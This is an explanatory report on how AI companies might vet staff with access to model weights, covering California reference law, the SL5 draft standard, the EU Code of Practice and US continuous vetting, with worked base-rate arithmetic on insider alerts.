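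Company B might still hear something informally. A researcher there may phone a friend at Company A and learn that the engineer left suddenly after a meeting with security. Such calls can reveal what an official reference leaves out, but they favour people with well-connected friends. The friend may have heard only part of what happened, for example that the engineer "stole the model", and the engineer has no chance to correct a false rumour.

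The outcome would be different in some other trades. Airlines and brokerages must obtain or receive certain records about the people they hire, and some retailers check databases that many employers share. Company B has no right to see Company A's file and no shared database to check.

### Why former employers say little

Suppose Company B calls Company A's head of security and asks what happened. Company A's lawyers would have several reasons to tell the head of security not to answer, even if he or she considers the engineer a serious risk. California law matters most because many of the leading AI companies have their main offices there.

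Defamation is the publication of a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Truth is a defence, but the company may have to spend a lot of time and money proving it. The company also has to choose its words carefully. Company A could prove that the engineer copied weights to an unapproved server, but not that the engineer stole them or meant to sell them, and a manager giving a reference by telephone might easily say "stole".

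Section 47(c) of California's Civil Code gives a former employer a qualified privilege when it answers a prospective employer's request about an applicant's job performance or qualifications. The applicant cannot win a defamation claim merely by showing that the employer's statement was false, so long as the employer relied on credible evidence and spoke without malice. Malice means, roughly, ill will towards the applicant or a lack of reasonable grounds for believing the statement. The section also lets employers say whether they would rehire someone.

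So Company A could probably give a careful, factual answer and win any lawsuit that followed. But the engineer could still sue, claim that a manager bore a grudge and demand the internal emails about the dismissal. The privilege for references also covers only replies to a request. If Company A rang Company B unprompted, it would have to rely on the section's more general protection for communications between people with a common interest, which is a less certain defence.

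Another Californian statute, section 1050 of the Labor Code, makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to prevent, or try to prevent, a former employee from getting a job. The former employee can also sue for three times the damage. If asked, an employer may still truthfully explain why someone left. But a mistake in a reference could be expensive, because an engineer who loses an offer at a leading AI company may lose a great deal in salary and shares, and a court could award three times that amount.

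A settlement can also prevent Company A from answering Company B's questions frankly. If Company A has promised to give only a title and dates, saying more would breach the contract, even if every word were true and privileged. The engineer agrees to these terms to protect their career, and Company A agrees in order to get its devices back quickly and avoid a public dispute. Company B has no part in the negotiation but bears the risk of hiring the engineer without the withheld information.

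Competition between AI companies adds a further difficulty, because a warning to a rival can look like an attempt to stop people from leaving. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees through its lawsuit. In its counterclaims against Apple, OpenAI complained of a "trap" for departing staff and their new employers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. Whether or not these complaints have merit, a company that starts sending frank warnings about departing staff should expect to have its letters quoted against it in court.

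### Liability for misleading praise

Former employers can also face liability for references that are too favorable. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a student alleged that a school administrator had sexually assaulted her. Officials at his earlier school districts had written him glowing recommendations that didn't mention previous complaints of sexual misconduct they allegedly knew about. The California Supreme Court allowed her misrepresentation claims against those districts to proceed. It held that someone who writes a recommendation must not misrepresent a former employee's character or qualifications if doing so creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to others.

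*Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008) shows even more clearly what a cautious employer should do, because two former employers gave different replies about the same man. An anaesthetist in Louisiana lost his job after his partners concluded that he was working while impaired by drugs. Two of the partners nevertheless wrote letters praising him, and Kadlec, a hospital in Washington State, hired him. A patient in his care suffered catastrophic brain damage. Kadlec settled with her family and then sued both the partners' practice and the Louisiana hospital where he had worked.

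The federal appeals court held that the partners' letters were misleading and that the partners could be liable for them. The Louisiana hospital had known about concerns over the anaesthetist's drug use, but it sent only a short letter confirming the dates when he had been on its staff. The court found that the hospital was not liable, because this letter was not misleading and the hospital had no duty to disclose more.

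It is unclear how far these decisions would apply to stolen weights. *Randi W.* concerned physical injury, whereas the immediate loss from a stolen model is financial. *Kadlec* concerned a financial loss, the cost of the settlement, but that loss arose from a patient's injury, and the court was applying Louisiana law. Even so, a lawyer would draw the same practical advice for Company A from both cases, which is that it should not call the engineer trustworthy but has no general duty to warn the next employer.

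Company A is therefore safest saying as little as possible. Praise could make it liable to Company B, and criticism could lead the engineer to bring a claim. Giving only a job title and dates avoids both risks, and using the same wording for everyone who leaves prevents anyone from reading meaning into its refusal to say more.

Company B could reduce Company A's legal risk in answering frankly by asking the engineer to sign a release that allows Company A to disclose any finding that the engineer broke its rules on handling weights. Consent is generally a defence to defamation, and the engineer could agree to waive the settlement's restriction. Company B would also learn something from a refusal to sign, though an engineer might refuse because a finding was unfair. Even with a release, Company A could decline to reply, because replying would take up its lawyers' time and reveal a failure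 of its own security, all to protect a competitor.

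## Vetting rules written for AI companies: the SL5 tiers and the EU Code of Practice

In the invented case, Company A is safest saying almost nothing about the engineer it dismissed, so Company B has to rely on its own checks. Two recent texts describe what such checks should be at an AI company. A draft standard from the SL5 Task Force sets out five levels of vetting but is not binding. A European Union code of practice, which many of the largest developers have signed, covers background checks in a few lines. Neither requires a company to tell the next employer what it learned about someone who left.

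### The attacker the SL5 draft assumes

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of the five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. A company at this level could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. Current best practice at AI companies falls short of it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The non-profit institute hosts the task force, which wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within about six months of deciding to.

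In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the task force's first draft. Security engineers from AI companies worked on it. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that the people named do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

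The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to a thousand people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. They can work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using state infrastructure and access that took decades to build. The draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, because a thief could use their models to build better ones. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the threat could arrive before the defences. The institute thinks it likely will unless companies change course.

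Such an attacker could train an infiltrator to pass ordinary checks, so the draft combines vetting with other controls. It protects model weights, research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, and the protected models' inputs and outputs.

### Five sensitivity levels

Under the draft, a company gives every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. It reviews these levels every year and whenever a job changes significantly. Staff of outside developers get a level too.

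| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Heavier than at SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
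| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus verified interviews with the person and their referees | Heavier than at SenL-3 | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use. Everyone completes the form, including people at SenL-1, so an accountant with no access to the weights would disclose much the same personal history as a researcher. This gives the company a file on anyone who later moves to a more sensitive job. It also creates a collection of private information about the whole staff, which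 a foreign intelligence service could use to choose whom to approach.

The obligations at SenL-3 and SenL-4 match the warning signs in the two prosecutions fairly well. The limits on second jobs would have covered Linwei Ding's posts at two Chinese companies, and the duty to report foreign contacts would have covered the Saudi royal's alleged recruitment of Abdulrahman Alfozan. Ding would also have had to report his five months in China, but he had already ignored a similar rule at Google. Notice of travel is more useful because a company can check it. If a login comes from Beijing and the employee has reported no trip, the security team has a reason to ask questions.

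Thiergart and colleagues want the security, legal and personnel departments to monitor staff as one team that can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls. The catalogue's notes on insider threats stress personnel records because quarrels with colleagues and long-running resentment often come before some insider crimes. The notes also warn that using those records raises serious privacy concerns, and they call for lawyers to take part.

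Most of the detail is in a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework, which the draft dates to November 2025. It defines each level exactly and lists the adjudication criteria and the events that should trigger action. The standard itself specifies how many levels a company should create and how often it should repeat the checks, but not which findings should keep someone out of SenL-5. A company using only the standard would still have to decide, for instance, whether an applicant with a brother in a foreign army may become a custodian.

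### How much rescreening adds

The difference between repeat checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5 is small. Over five years in the same job, someone would go through three at SenL-1 and four at SenL-5. The six-monthly screening that RAND proposed in 2024 would mean about ten. But "screening" may mean different things in the two proposals, and a quick search of records twice a year could cost less than one round of interviews.

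Ding's main uploads lasted just under a year, so they could all have fallen between two SenL-5 checks. With checks every six months, at least one would have taken place during the uploads. But a search of outside records at that point could have found little beyond his work for the Chinese company Rongshu.

In addition to scheduled rescreening, the draft requires a company to rescreen people who move to a higher level and anyone whose monitoring raises an alert.

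### The two-person rule

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to approve sensitive operations on protected models or their encryption keys. For any operation on weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. Software should enforce the two-person rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. The rule is justified partly by the limits of private vetting, since a company that cannot be sure of any one person should not let anyone act alone.

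The rule works well against a lone insider but less well against two working together. Suppose a company has 20 custodians, the most people RAND would allow to copy the weights at its third security level, and two of them work for the same foreign service. Twenty people can form 190 pairs, so if the company picks a pair at random for each operation, the chance that it picks those two is 1 in 190. But if it draws one pair every working day, the chance that they are on duty together at least once in a 250-day year is about 73 percent. Random pairing stops them from choosing the day, and they still need an operation that gives them something to steal. Even so, the company needs to vet them both. An insider may not need a disloyal partner at all if an honest one approves requests without reading them.

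Two people must also be present at all times in the draft's Red Zones, the hardened rooms that contain every access point to the protected network. Only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do.

This could make SenL-5 a much bigger group than the word "custodian" suggests. As the draft is written, a researcher who works on the protected network but never handles weights would need either SenL-5 status or a full-time escort. Vetting hundreds of researchers to the highest level would be slow and expensive, and having custodians escort colleagues all day would be a poor use of the most trusted staff. A company could hardly do either within the six months the task force allows for reaching SL5 unless it had started vetting years earlier.

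### Government vetting or a private scheme

The draft describes the five levels as the closest private companies can feasibly get to government clearance. It also describes private vetting as inherently limited, and lists whether such vetting can be enough for SL5 as one of its main open questions.

*Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's working copy of the screening rule, responds to this doubt by offering two routes. Under a formal government partnership, officials would use their existing powers to investigate staff and decide whom to approve, and the government's own rules on repeat investigations would replace the 13 and 18 months. The task force believes this route gives the strongest assurance, but the government would have to take part and might need new legal authority. Under the private route, a company applies the five levels itself. It can start without waiting for anyone,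 although the task force thinks it would benefit greatly from information that governments hold.

A government would mainly add information. A private investigator can confirm that an applicant studied in a certain city and worked for a certain firm, but an intelligence service may know that the firm is a front or that one of the referees recruits spies. That knowledge could be decisive in vetting against the attacker the draft describes. The drawback is that officials would then have a say in who works at a private company, and a researcher they rejected might never learn why.

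The government route has attracted some political interest. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and names personnel security among its main needs. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum lists help with personnel vetting as one form of support for AI companies. Neither route is ready for an international workforce. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether the proposed monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

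### Background checks in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them against theft, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to show that they do. In the security appendix to its Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model parameters (the Code's term for weights). They also promise to check people with access to the systems that control who can reach those parameters.

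This fairly broad group includes infrastructure engineers who set permissions but never open a weight file, and researchers who are due to join a team that uses the weights. It also includes outside experts who test a model before release, because the Code applies the same background check rule to their access.

The background-check rule does not cover people who can reach only secrets other than model weights. Ding took chip and data centre designs, and a company could comply fully without checking an engineer who sees only such documents. The rule would also not cover staff who can read OpenAI's shared code repository if, as OpenAI says, it holds no weights. The SL5 draft would give all of these people a level.

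The security rules also exempt some models entirely. A company need not apply them to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and they stop applying to any model once its developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. This is sensible, because vetting staff to protect a model that is already public, or less capable than a public one, would achieve nothing.

The appendix does not define a background check. It does not specify which records to search, how many years to cover or what criteria to use for adjudication. A company could reasonably claim to have done a background check whether it interviewed ten former colleagues or only confirmed the applicant's identity, searched one court register and collected a neutral reference.

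It also sets no interval for repeating the check. The stated aim is to protect the weights from insiders "attempting to gain work-related access", which describes infiltrators better than employees who become a threat after they are hired. Signatories must, however, review at least every six months who is authorised to reach the weights. A company could therefore confirm twice a year that an engineer still needs access without ever reassessing whether the engineer can be trusted.

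Two other measures partly fill this gap. Signatories train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and they carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check whether their defences against insiders work. The appendix does not define this testing, which could mean an interview, a questionnaire or a staged attempt to buy an employee's password. These methods would produce very different evidence, and staff would feel very differently about them.

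Even the background check is not strictly compulsory. A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if it justifies the change to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Each company also decides which attackers its security should withstand. It must consider insiders and its models' abilities, but the Code has no equivalent of the SL5 draft's billion-dollar attacker. A company that prepares mainly for criminals could justify a much lighter check than one that prepares for a foreign intelligence service.

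### Who has signed the Code, and its legal force

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the background checks. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not listed.

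Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Act is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, seeking access to a model or ordering a recall, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

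The Commission therefore does not enforce the Code's line about background checks directly. If it thought a company protected its weights poorly, it would have to argue that the company had broken the Act. A signatory that had vetted its staff could cite the Code in its defence, although following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. Meta did not sign the Code, so it could not use that defence, but it might satisfy the Act with its own measures, including the same checks.

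### What companies disclose about their vetting

By signing the Code of Practice, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly committed to check the backgrounds of people with weight access, or to use an equally effective measure. Outsiders learn little from this about what each company does. Signatories have to describe their security measures to the AI Office and explain how far they match guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. The AI Office receives the full description, except for redactions required by national security laws, while the public gets at most a summary.

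Participation in the SL5 Task Force shows even less about how a company vets its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic let senior security staff help with the draft, which suggests that they take the problem seriously, but neither has to adopt the five levels or reveal whether it uses anything like them. Applicants, customers and rival companies cannot tell from the signatures or the acknowledgements how often either company rechecks its staff, or what would lead it to revoke someone's access.

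Delaney and colleagues propose more specific disclosures. They want a developer's risk report to summarise the background checks it runs before hiring for high-risk roles, and include any cases where employees or contractors broke or ignored security rules, whether or not they meant harm. They accept that even world-class vetting cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

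Their list of reassuring evidence also includes a low number of flagged individuals, which is harder to interpret. A company may flag few people because its staff are careful or because its monitoring is poor. A count of flagged staff at Google would not have included Ding during the year of his main uploads. The number would be more informative alongside a test of the monitoring, such as planting violations and measuring how many the security team finds and how quickly.

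### What Company B would learn about the engineer

If Companies A and B had both signed the Code and followed the SL5 draft, Company A would probably catch the engineer sooner than nine days after the copying, because the Code calls for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. Company A would also have a fuller file on the engineer, with a disclosure form, interview notes and monitoring logs.

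Company A might also have to report the incident. The Code gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which weights leave the company. A careless copy on a rented server may or may not count as serious. If it did, the report would cover the dates, the chain of events and the root cause, but the Code doesn't require it to name the person responsible. The AI Office also has to keep such information confidential. Company B could therefore hire the person who copied the weights without knowing about the incident, even if the AI Office knew.

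Company B's own checks would improve. Its disclosure form could include the direct question about past dismissals that its application form lacked. For a job at SenL-4 or above, its investigators would interview referees instead of accepting a letter. But Company A's managers would still have to consider the settlement and the risk of a lawsuit, and neither text requires them to speak to Company B's investigators. The post-employment restrictions on SenL-5 staff would not help, because they bind only the former employee.

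The five levels could still make records easier to pass on. If both companies used the same form, interviews and criteria, Company B would know what a SenL-4 decision at Company A meant and might not have to repeat all the work. Reciprocity between government agencies is based on the same idea. Between companies, it would need a provision that the draft's personnel chapter does not contain, and some reason to trust a rival's judgement. Thiergart and colleagues question whether a company that certifies its own secure rooms gives any meaningful assurance, and the same doubt applies to a company that certifies its own staff. Under the government route, every company could in principle rely on one official decision, though the working copy does not guarantee this.

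A positive decision is also easy to share, but Company B most needs to know that Company A withdrew the engineer's access, and why. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing between AI companies second in importance among all the security priorities. They meant sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons learned, which can help every company improve its defences without identifying anyone.

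The omission from the SL5 draft may be deliberate. Version 0.1 covers only measures that companies must start years ahead, such as special buildings and new chips, and leaves many others for later versions. But an agreement between rivals to share findings about their staff arguably also has to be started years ahead, because they would have to settle what to record, who could see it and how an engineer could contest a mistake before any of them could safely send a file.

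## Continuous vetting in the US security clearance system

The US government has already had to settle these questions for the millions of civil servants, soldiers and contractors it vets. It keeps its decisions about them in shared databases, expects agencies to accept one another's decisions, and lets people contest a refusal. Automated continuous vetting has largely replaced periodic reinvestigation, in which investigators repeated the whole check after a fixed number of years.

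### Periodic reinvestigation and its failures

Under the old model, investigators could spend months vetting an applicant for a clearance. They typically reinvestigated after five years for highly sensitive posts and ten years for less sensitive ones. Between investigations, the government relied mostly on employees and their managers to report problems, and an agency might not discover misconduct until years later, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). The council brings together the officials in charge of federal vetting.

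In September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer contractor with a Secret clearance, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. The Navy had cleared him in 2008 and was not due to check him again for ten years. The original investigators knew of an arrest in Seattle but never obtained the police report, so their file did not mention that he had shot out a car's tyres. Police in Texas arrested him in 2010 after he fired a gun in his flat. About six weeks before the attack, he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices, and they informed the local naval base. His employer briefly withdrew his access, then restored it without reporting its concerns to the government. An automated search might have found the 2010 arrest, but the people responsible for his clearance would have learned of the events of his last weeks only if someone had told them.

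Edward Snowden passed a reinvestigation in 2011, two years before he gave journalists a large collection of documents from the National Security Agency (NSA). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a government review found this check inadequate because investigators had not verified his account of an earlier security violation and had learned little from anyone who knew him except his mother and girlfriend. The *New York Times* reported that a critical note by his supervisor at the CIA, his former employer, never reached the NSA or its contractors, though the CIA disputed part of that account.

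The same company, USIS, had investigated both men for the government. In 2014, the Justice Department accused it of submitting at least 665,000 investigations without proper review, and USIS later settled. More frequent checks would have added little if they were not properly reviewed.

The government was also short of investigators. After hackers stole millions of background investigation records in 2015, it lost much of its capacity to investigate, and by 2018 it had about 725,000 open cases. A Top Secret clearance took 411 days and a Secret one 173. That year the council launched a reform programme, Trusted Workforce 2.0, and by early 2021 it had cut the backlog to under 200,000 cases and the waits to 141 and 74 days. Reinvestigations had been part of the workload, so replacing them with automated searches could save labour as well as find problems sooner.

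### How continuous vetting works

An agency enrols people in continuous vetting once an adjudicator has approved them. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued by ODNI and OPM, which set vetting policy, require the agency to record the enrolment in a government-wide database. If someone works for several agencies, one takes primary responsibility for the searches, so that the agencies don't duplicate them or each assume that another is running them.

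Applicants agree to later searches when they sign the releases that come with their questionnaire. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* explains that the federal law on these criminal record requests requires written consent and restricts how agencies may use the records. The same article describes an audit of the government's screening of airport workers. The auditors found that the government had used inaccurate identity details for some workers and had not enrolled others in the FBI's monitoring programme. A search under the wrong details may miss a person's criminal record and give the same result as if they had none.

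The searches cover criminal records, terrorism watchlists, credit files, foreign travel, banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and public records such as bankruptcies. They also check whether another agency has changed its decision about the person. To learn of arrests, the government uses the FBI's Rap Back service, which keeps an employee's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency when police submit a match. NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, heard in March that contractors would join Rap Back in three phases. The first covers people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018.

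When a search finds something new, the system sends an alert. Staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background checks, then check whether the record belongs to the right person and is serious enough to pursue. The agency may already know about it, because people with clearances must report arrests and certain other events themselves. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a DCSA official described using AI in vetting for "little tiny decisions" that staff then review.

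If questions remain about the record, investigators may ask the person for an explanation, request documents or interview others. The Energy Department told NISPPAC that it now carries out a full reinvestigation only when it cannot resolve an alert or an employee's own report in any other way.

An adjudicator then weighs the findings against the same standards used in the original decision. A missed loan payment may change nothing if the person has a repayment plan. After a serious arrest, the agency may suspend access while it investigates and may eventually revoke the clearance. Before revoking a contractor's clearance, it must issue a Statement of Reasons setting out its case, and the person can reply and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

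### Enrolment, alerts and the time gained

The government had enrolled its whole national security workforce in continuous vetting by the end of 2022. By mid-2026, it covered 78 percent of everyone the government vets, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. It covered only 54 percent of people in "public trust" posts, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Agencies had been due to finish enrolling this group by September 2025. The council rated its progress on managing risk "Poor", meaning it was well short of its targets.

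At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Some public trust workers may therefore have neither reinvestigations nor continuous vetting until their agencies enrol them.

At a meeting in September, DCSA said that about 948,000 contractors were enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of the total (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). That implies about 3.8 million people in all. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported 984,000 contractors from the same meeting, so one of the figures may have two digits swapped.

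Each quarter, continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts for every hundred people enrolled, according to an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. For 3.8 million people, that would be about 43,000 alerts a quarter. The Department of Homeland Security alone reported more than 500,000 in one quarter, so it probably counts matches that the 1.13 figure excludes. It classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent, or about 10,000, as high, and took 13 days on average to review an alert.

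Some alerts require an investigator, and the number of these cases waiting at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. An employer that buys automated searches without hiring people to follow up on the results could develop a similar backlog.

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier than reinvestigation for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. These figures look high, because if problems start at random times between checks, a five-year cycle delays their discovery by two and a half years on average, and a ten-year cycle by five. Reinvestigations may have been running late, or people may have tended to get into trouble soon after a check. DCSA may also have overestimated the benefit, since it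 runs the service. Either way, the government is finding debts and arrests sooner, but the estimate does not measure how many spies or leakers it has stopped.

The government's vetting data has also been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of agencies' data on processing times was inaccurate, and a third of it was wrong by more than 20 percent. The Performance Accountability Council reported that GAO found similar problems with other measures.

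### The delayed computer system

Much of the remaining reform depends on an IT system called National Background Investigation Services. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but has repeatedly missed its deadlines, according to testimony by GAO (2026). In late 2023, the department told the council that it could not deliver the system as planned, and in 2024 the department drew up a new schedule.

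GAO judged the department's 2025 cost estimate reliable but found that the new schedule did not follow all best practices. For instance, the department had not completed an analysis of which risks were most likely to cause further delays. The council expects the national security workforce to move to the next version of continuous vetting in fiscal year 2028, if the system is ready.

An AI company with a few thousand employees could manage with much simpler software, though the 2015 theft is a reason to store as little personal information in it as possible.

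### What Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw

Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and began sharing classified information on the chat service Discord in 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

The government had enrolled all national security staff in continuous vetting by the end of 2022, so it was presumably searching records about Teixeira during at least the last months of the leaks. There was little for these searches to find, as with the conduct alleged against Alfozan.

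Prosecutors said that Teixeira's high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make racial threats, and that local police refused him a firearms card because of these remarks. Both events came before he received his clearance, so they belonged in the first adjudication. Later searches for new records would not have brought them up again.

His colleagues saw much more. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that they had known of up to four suspicious incidents. In September 2022, someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence. The next month, he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, and supervisors ordered him to stop looking into intelligence his job did not require. In January 2023, a colleague again saw him viewing material unrelated to his work.

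According to the inspector general, at least three people knew the details and deliberately withheld a full account from security officials because they feared the officials might overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leaks by several months.

This fear matters for any employer that relies on colleagues to speak up. People will hesitate to report a friend's odd behaviour if they expect the report to end the friend's career. They have less reason to stay silent if they have seen that earlier reports usually led only to a few questions.

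### The arithmetic of rare insiders

Alerts are also better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof, because spies are so rare that most of the people a test flags can be innocent. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Academies, gives the example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees who all take a lie detector test. The test is more accurate than the authors thought polygraphs would probably be in security screening. If the examiners set it to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent people also fail, and only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If the examiners require stronger signs of deception before failing someone, only 39 innocent people fail, but the test catches just two spies, and most of those who fail are still innocent.

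The same problem affects record searches. A hypothetical AI company has 1,000 staff, including one insider, which is the same proportion of wrongdoers. Over a year, its record searches have a 50 percent chance of raising an alert about the insider and a 4.5 percent chance of raising one about each other employee. The 4.5 percent figure is about four times the federal quarterly rate of 1.13 alerts per hundred people, and assumes that each alert concerns a different person. The 50 percent figure is a guess, and probably too high, because the records would have shown so little about Teixeira.

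| Expected result over a year | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The insider | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other 999 employees | 45 | 954 |

An employee with an alert has about a 1 in 90 chance of being the insider. The 45 other records may be accurate, since loyal people also get divorced, fall behind on loans and drive after drinking. They are false alarms only if the company treats them as evidence of betrayal. A year without an alert is also weak evidence, since it lowers the chance that someone is the insider from 0.1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

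Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. Even if the searches always caught the insider, the chance that a flagged employee was guilty would be only 2 percent. If the company instead cut false alarms by 90 percent, that chance would rise to 10 percent.

Suppose the company now investigates every alert, and its investigators clear 95 percent of the loyal employees and keep the insider under suspicion 80 percent of the time. On average, about two loyal employees would remain under suspicion each year, and the insider would remain under suspicion in two years out of five. Anyone still under suspicion would have only a 15 percent chance of being the insider, so the company would need specific evidence of wrongdoing before it dismissed someone.

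A second, independent signal can provide some of that evidence. If the company's logs showed unexplained copying by half of all insiders but only 1 percent of loyal staff, an employee with both a record alert and unexplained copying would have about a 36 percent chance of being the insider, compared with 1 percent from the record alone. This calculation assumes that the two signals are unrelated, but an engineer working long hours on a big project might have both money worries and unusual downloads.

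If the company dismissed everyone at the first alert, it would lose about 45 loyal employees a year and have an even chance of removing the insider. It would do better to ask each flagged employee for an explanation and review their recent activity. In a serious case, it could also suspend their ability to copy weights for a week or two while they did other work. This would protect the weights during the inquiry and do little harm to an innocent employee.

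In March 2026, the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. He also said that his office had reviewed 1,024 Statements of Reasons in a year and rejected 90 of them (almost 9 percent) as factually or legally inaccurate. Officials had already looked into these cases and decided that there were grounds to deny or revoke a clearance. A private company that acts on alerts without an independent reviewer would probably make similar mistakes and not find out.

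### Moving a clearance between agencies

A 2004 law requires agencies to accept one another's clearance investigations and decisions (reciprocity), with some exceptions. A 2018 directive from the Director of National Intelligence gives them five business days to decide on a reciprocity request. They can refuse if, for example, new adverse information has appeared, the earlier clearance was temporary, or the last investigation is more than seven years old.

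The new agency looks up the decision in a shared database, so it does not depend on a former manager being willing to talk. ODNI and OPM also require every agency to have a procedure for answering such requests. If a new agency takes over responsibility for someone at a higher level of clearance, it must resolve any open alerts and record the outcome. When someone works for more than one agency, the one with primary responsibility must tell the others about any alert. Under rules like these, Company A could not have kept its finding about the engineer only in its own files, and Company B would have known to ask about it.

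Reciprocity can save a lot of time. In mid-2019, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, took an average of 40 days to accept an existing clearance. By early 2026, the average was one day, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for that quarter. It has since risen to two days. ClearanceJobs reports that a contractor's employee who needs a first Top Secret clearance waits 243 days on average. The transfer figures cover only moves within the department, so they do not measure how quickly other agencies accept its decisions.

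Incomplete files cause some of the delays. Agencies decide separately whether someone may see classified information and whether they are suitable for a federal job, and a file may hold only the security decision. In September 2025, the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that they could rely on a favourable security decision when the suitability decision was missing.

Open alerts are harder to deal with. Jamison reported that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told the committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions or programmes. There is no clear deadline for resolving them. DCSA said that it had trouble contacting some of the people concerned, and contractors want it to involve their own security officers, who know who still works for them. Meanwhile, an employee may lose an opportunity because of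 a record that is most likely insignificant.

Sharing remains incomplete in other ways. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is still building a system to help intelligence agencies exchange vetting data. A policy on sharing information about insider threats had been in development for more than three years by March 2026, when officials told NISPPAC that it was nearly ready for signature.

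Reciprocity also applies only within government work. When someone leaves that work altogether, their agency must end their enrolment in continuous vetting. An engineer who moves from a defence laboratory to an AI company can say they held a clearance, but the government will not normally send the company their file or warn it about a later arrest.

### What a private employer can search

An AI company cannot enrol staff in the federal system just because they can reach model weights, which are the company's own property. Its employees can get clearances if they need them for classified government work. For everyone else, the company has to build its own checks from a narrower range of records.

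| Information | Federal continuous vetting | Private employer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests and convictions | FBI files and notices of new arrests | Court records and commercial databases; FBI files only if a specific law allows it |
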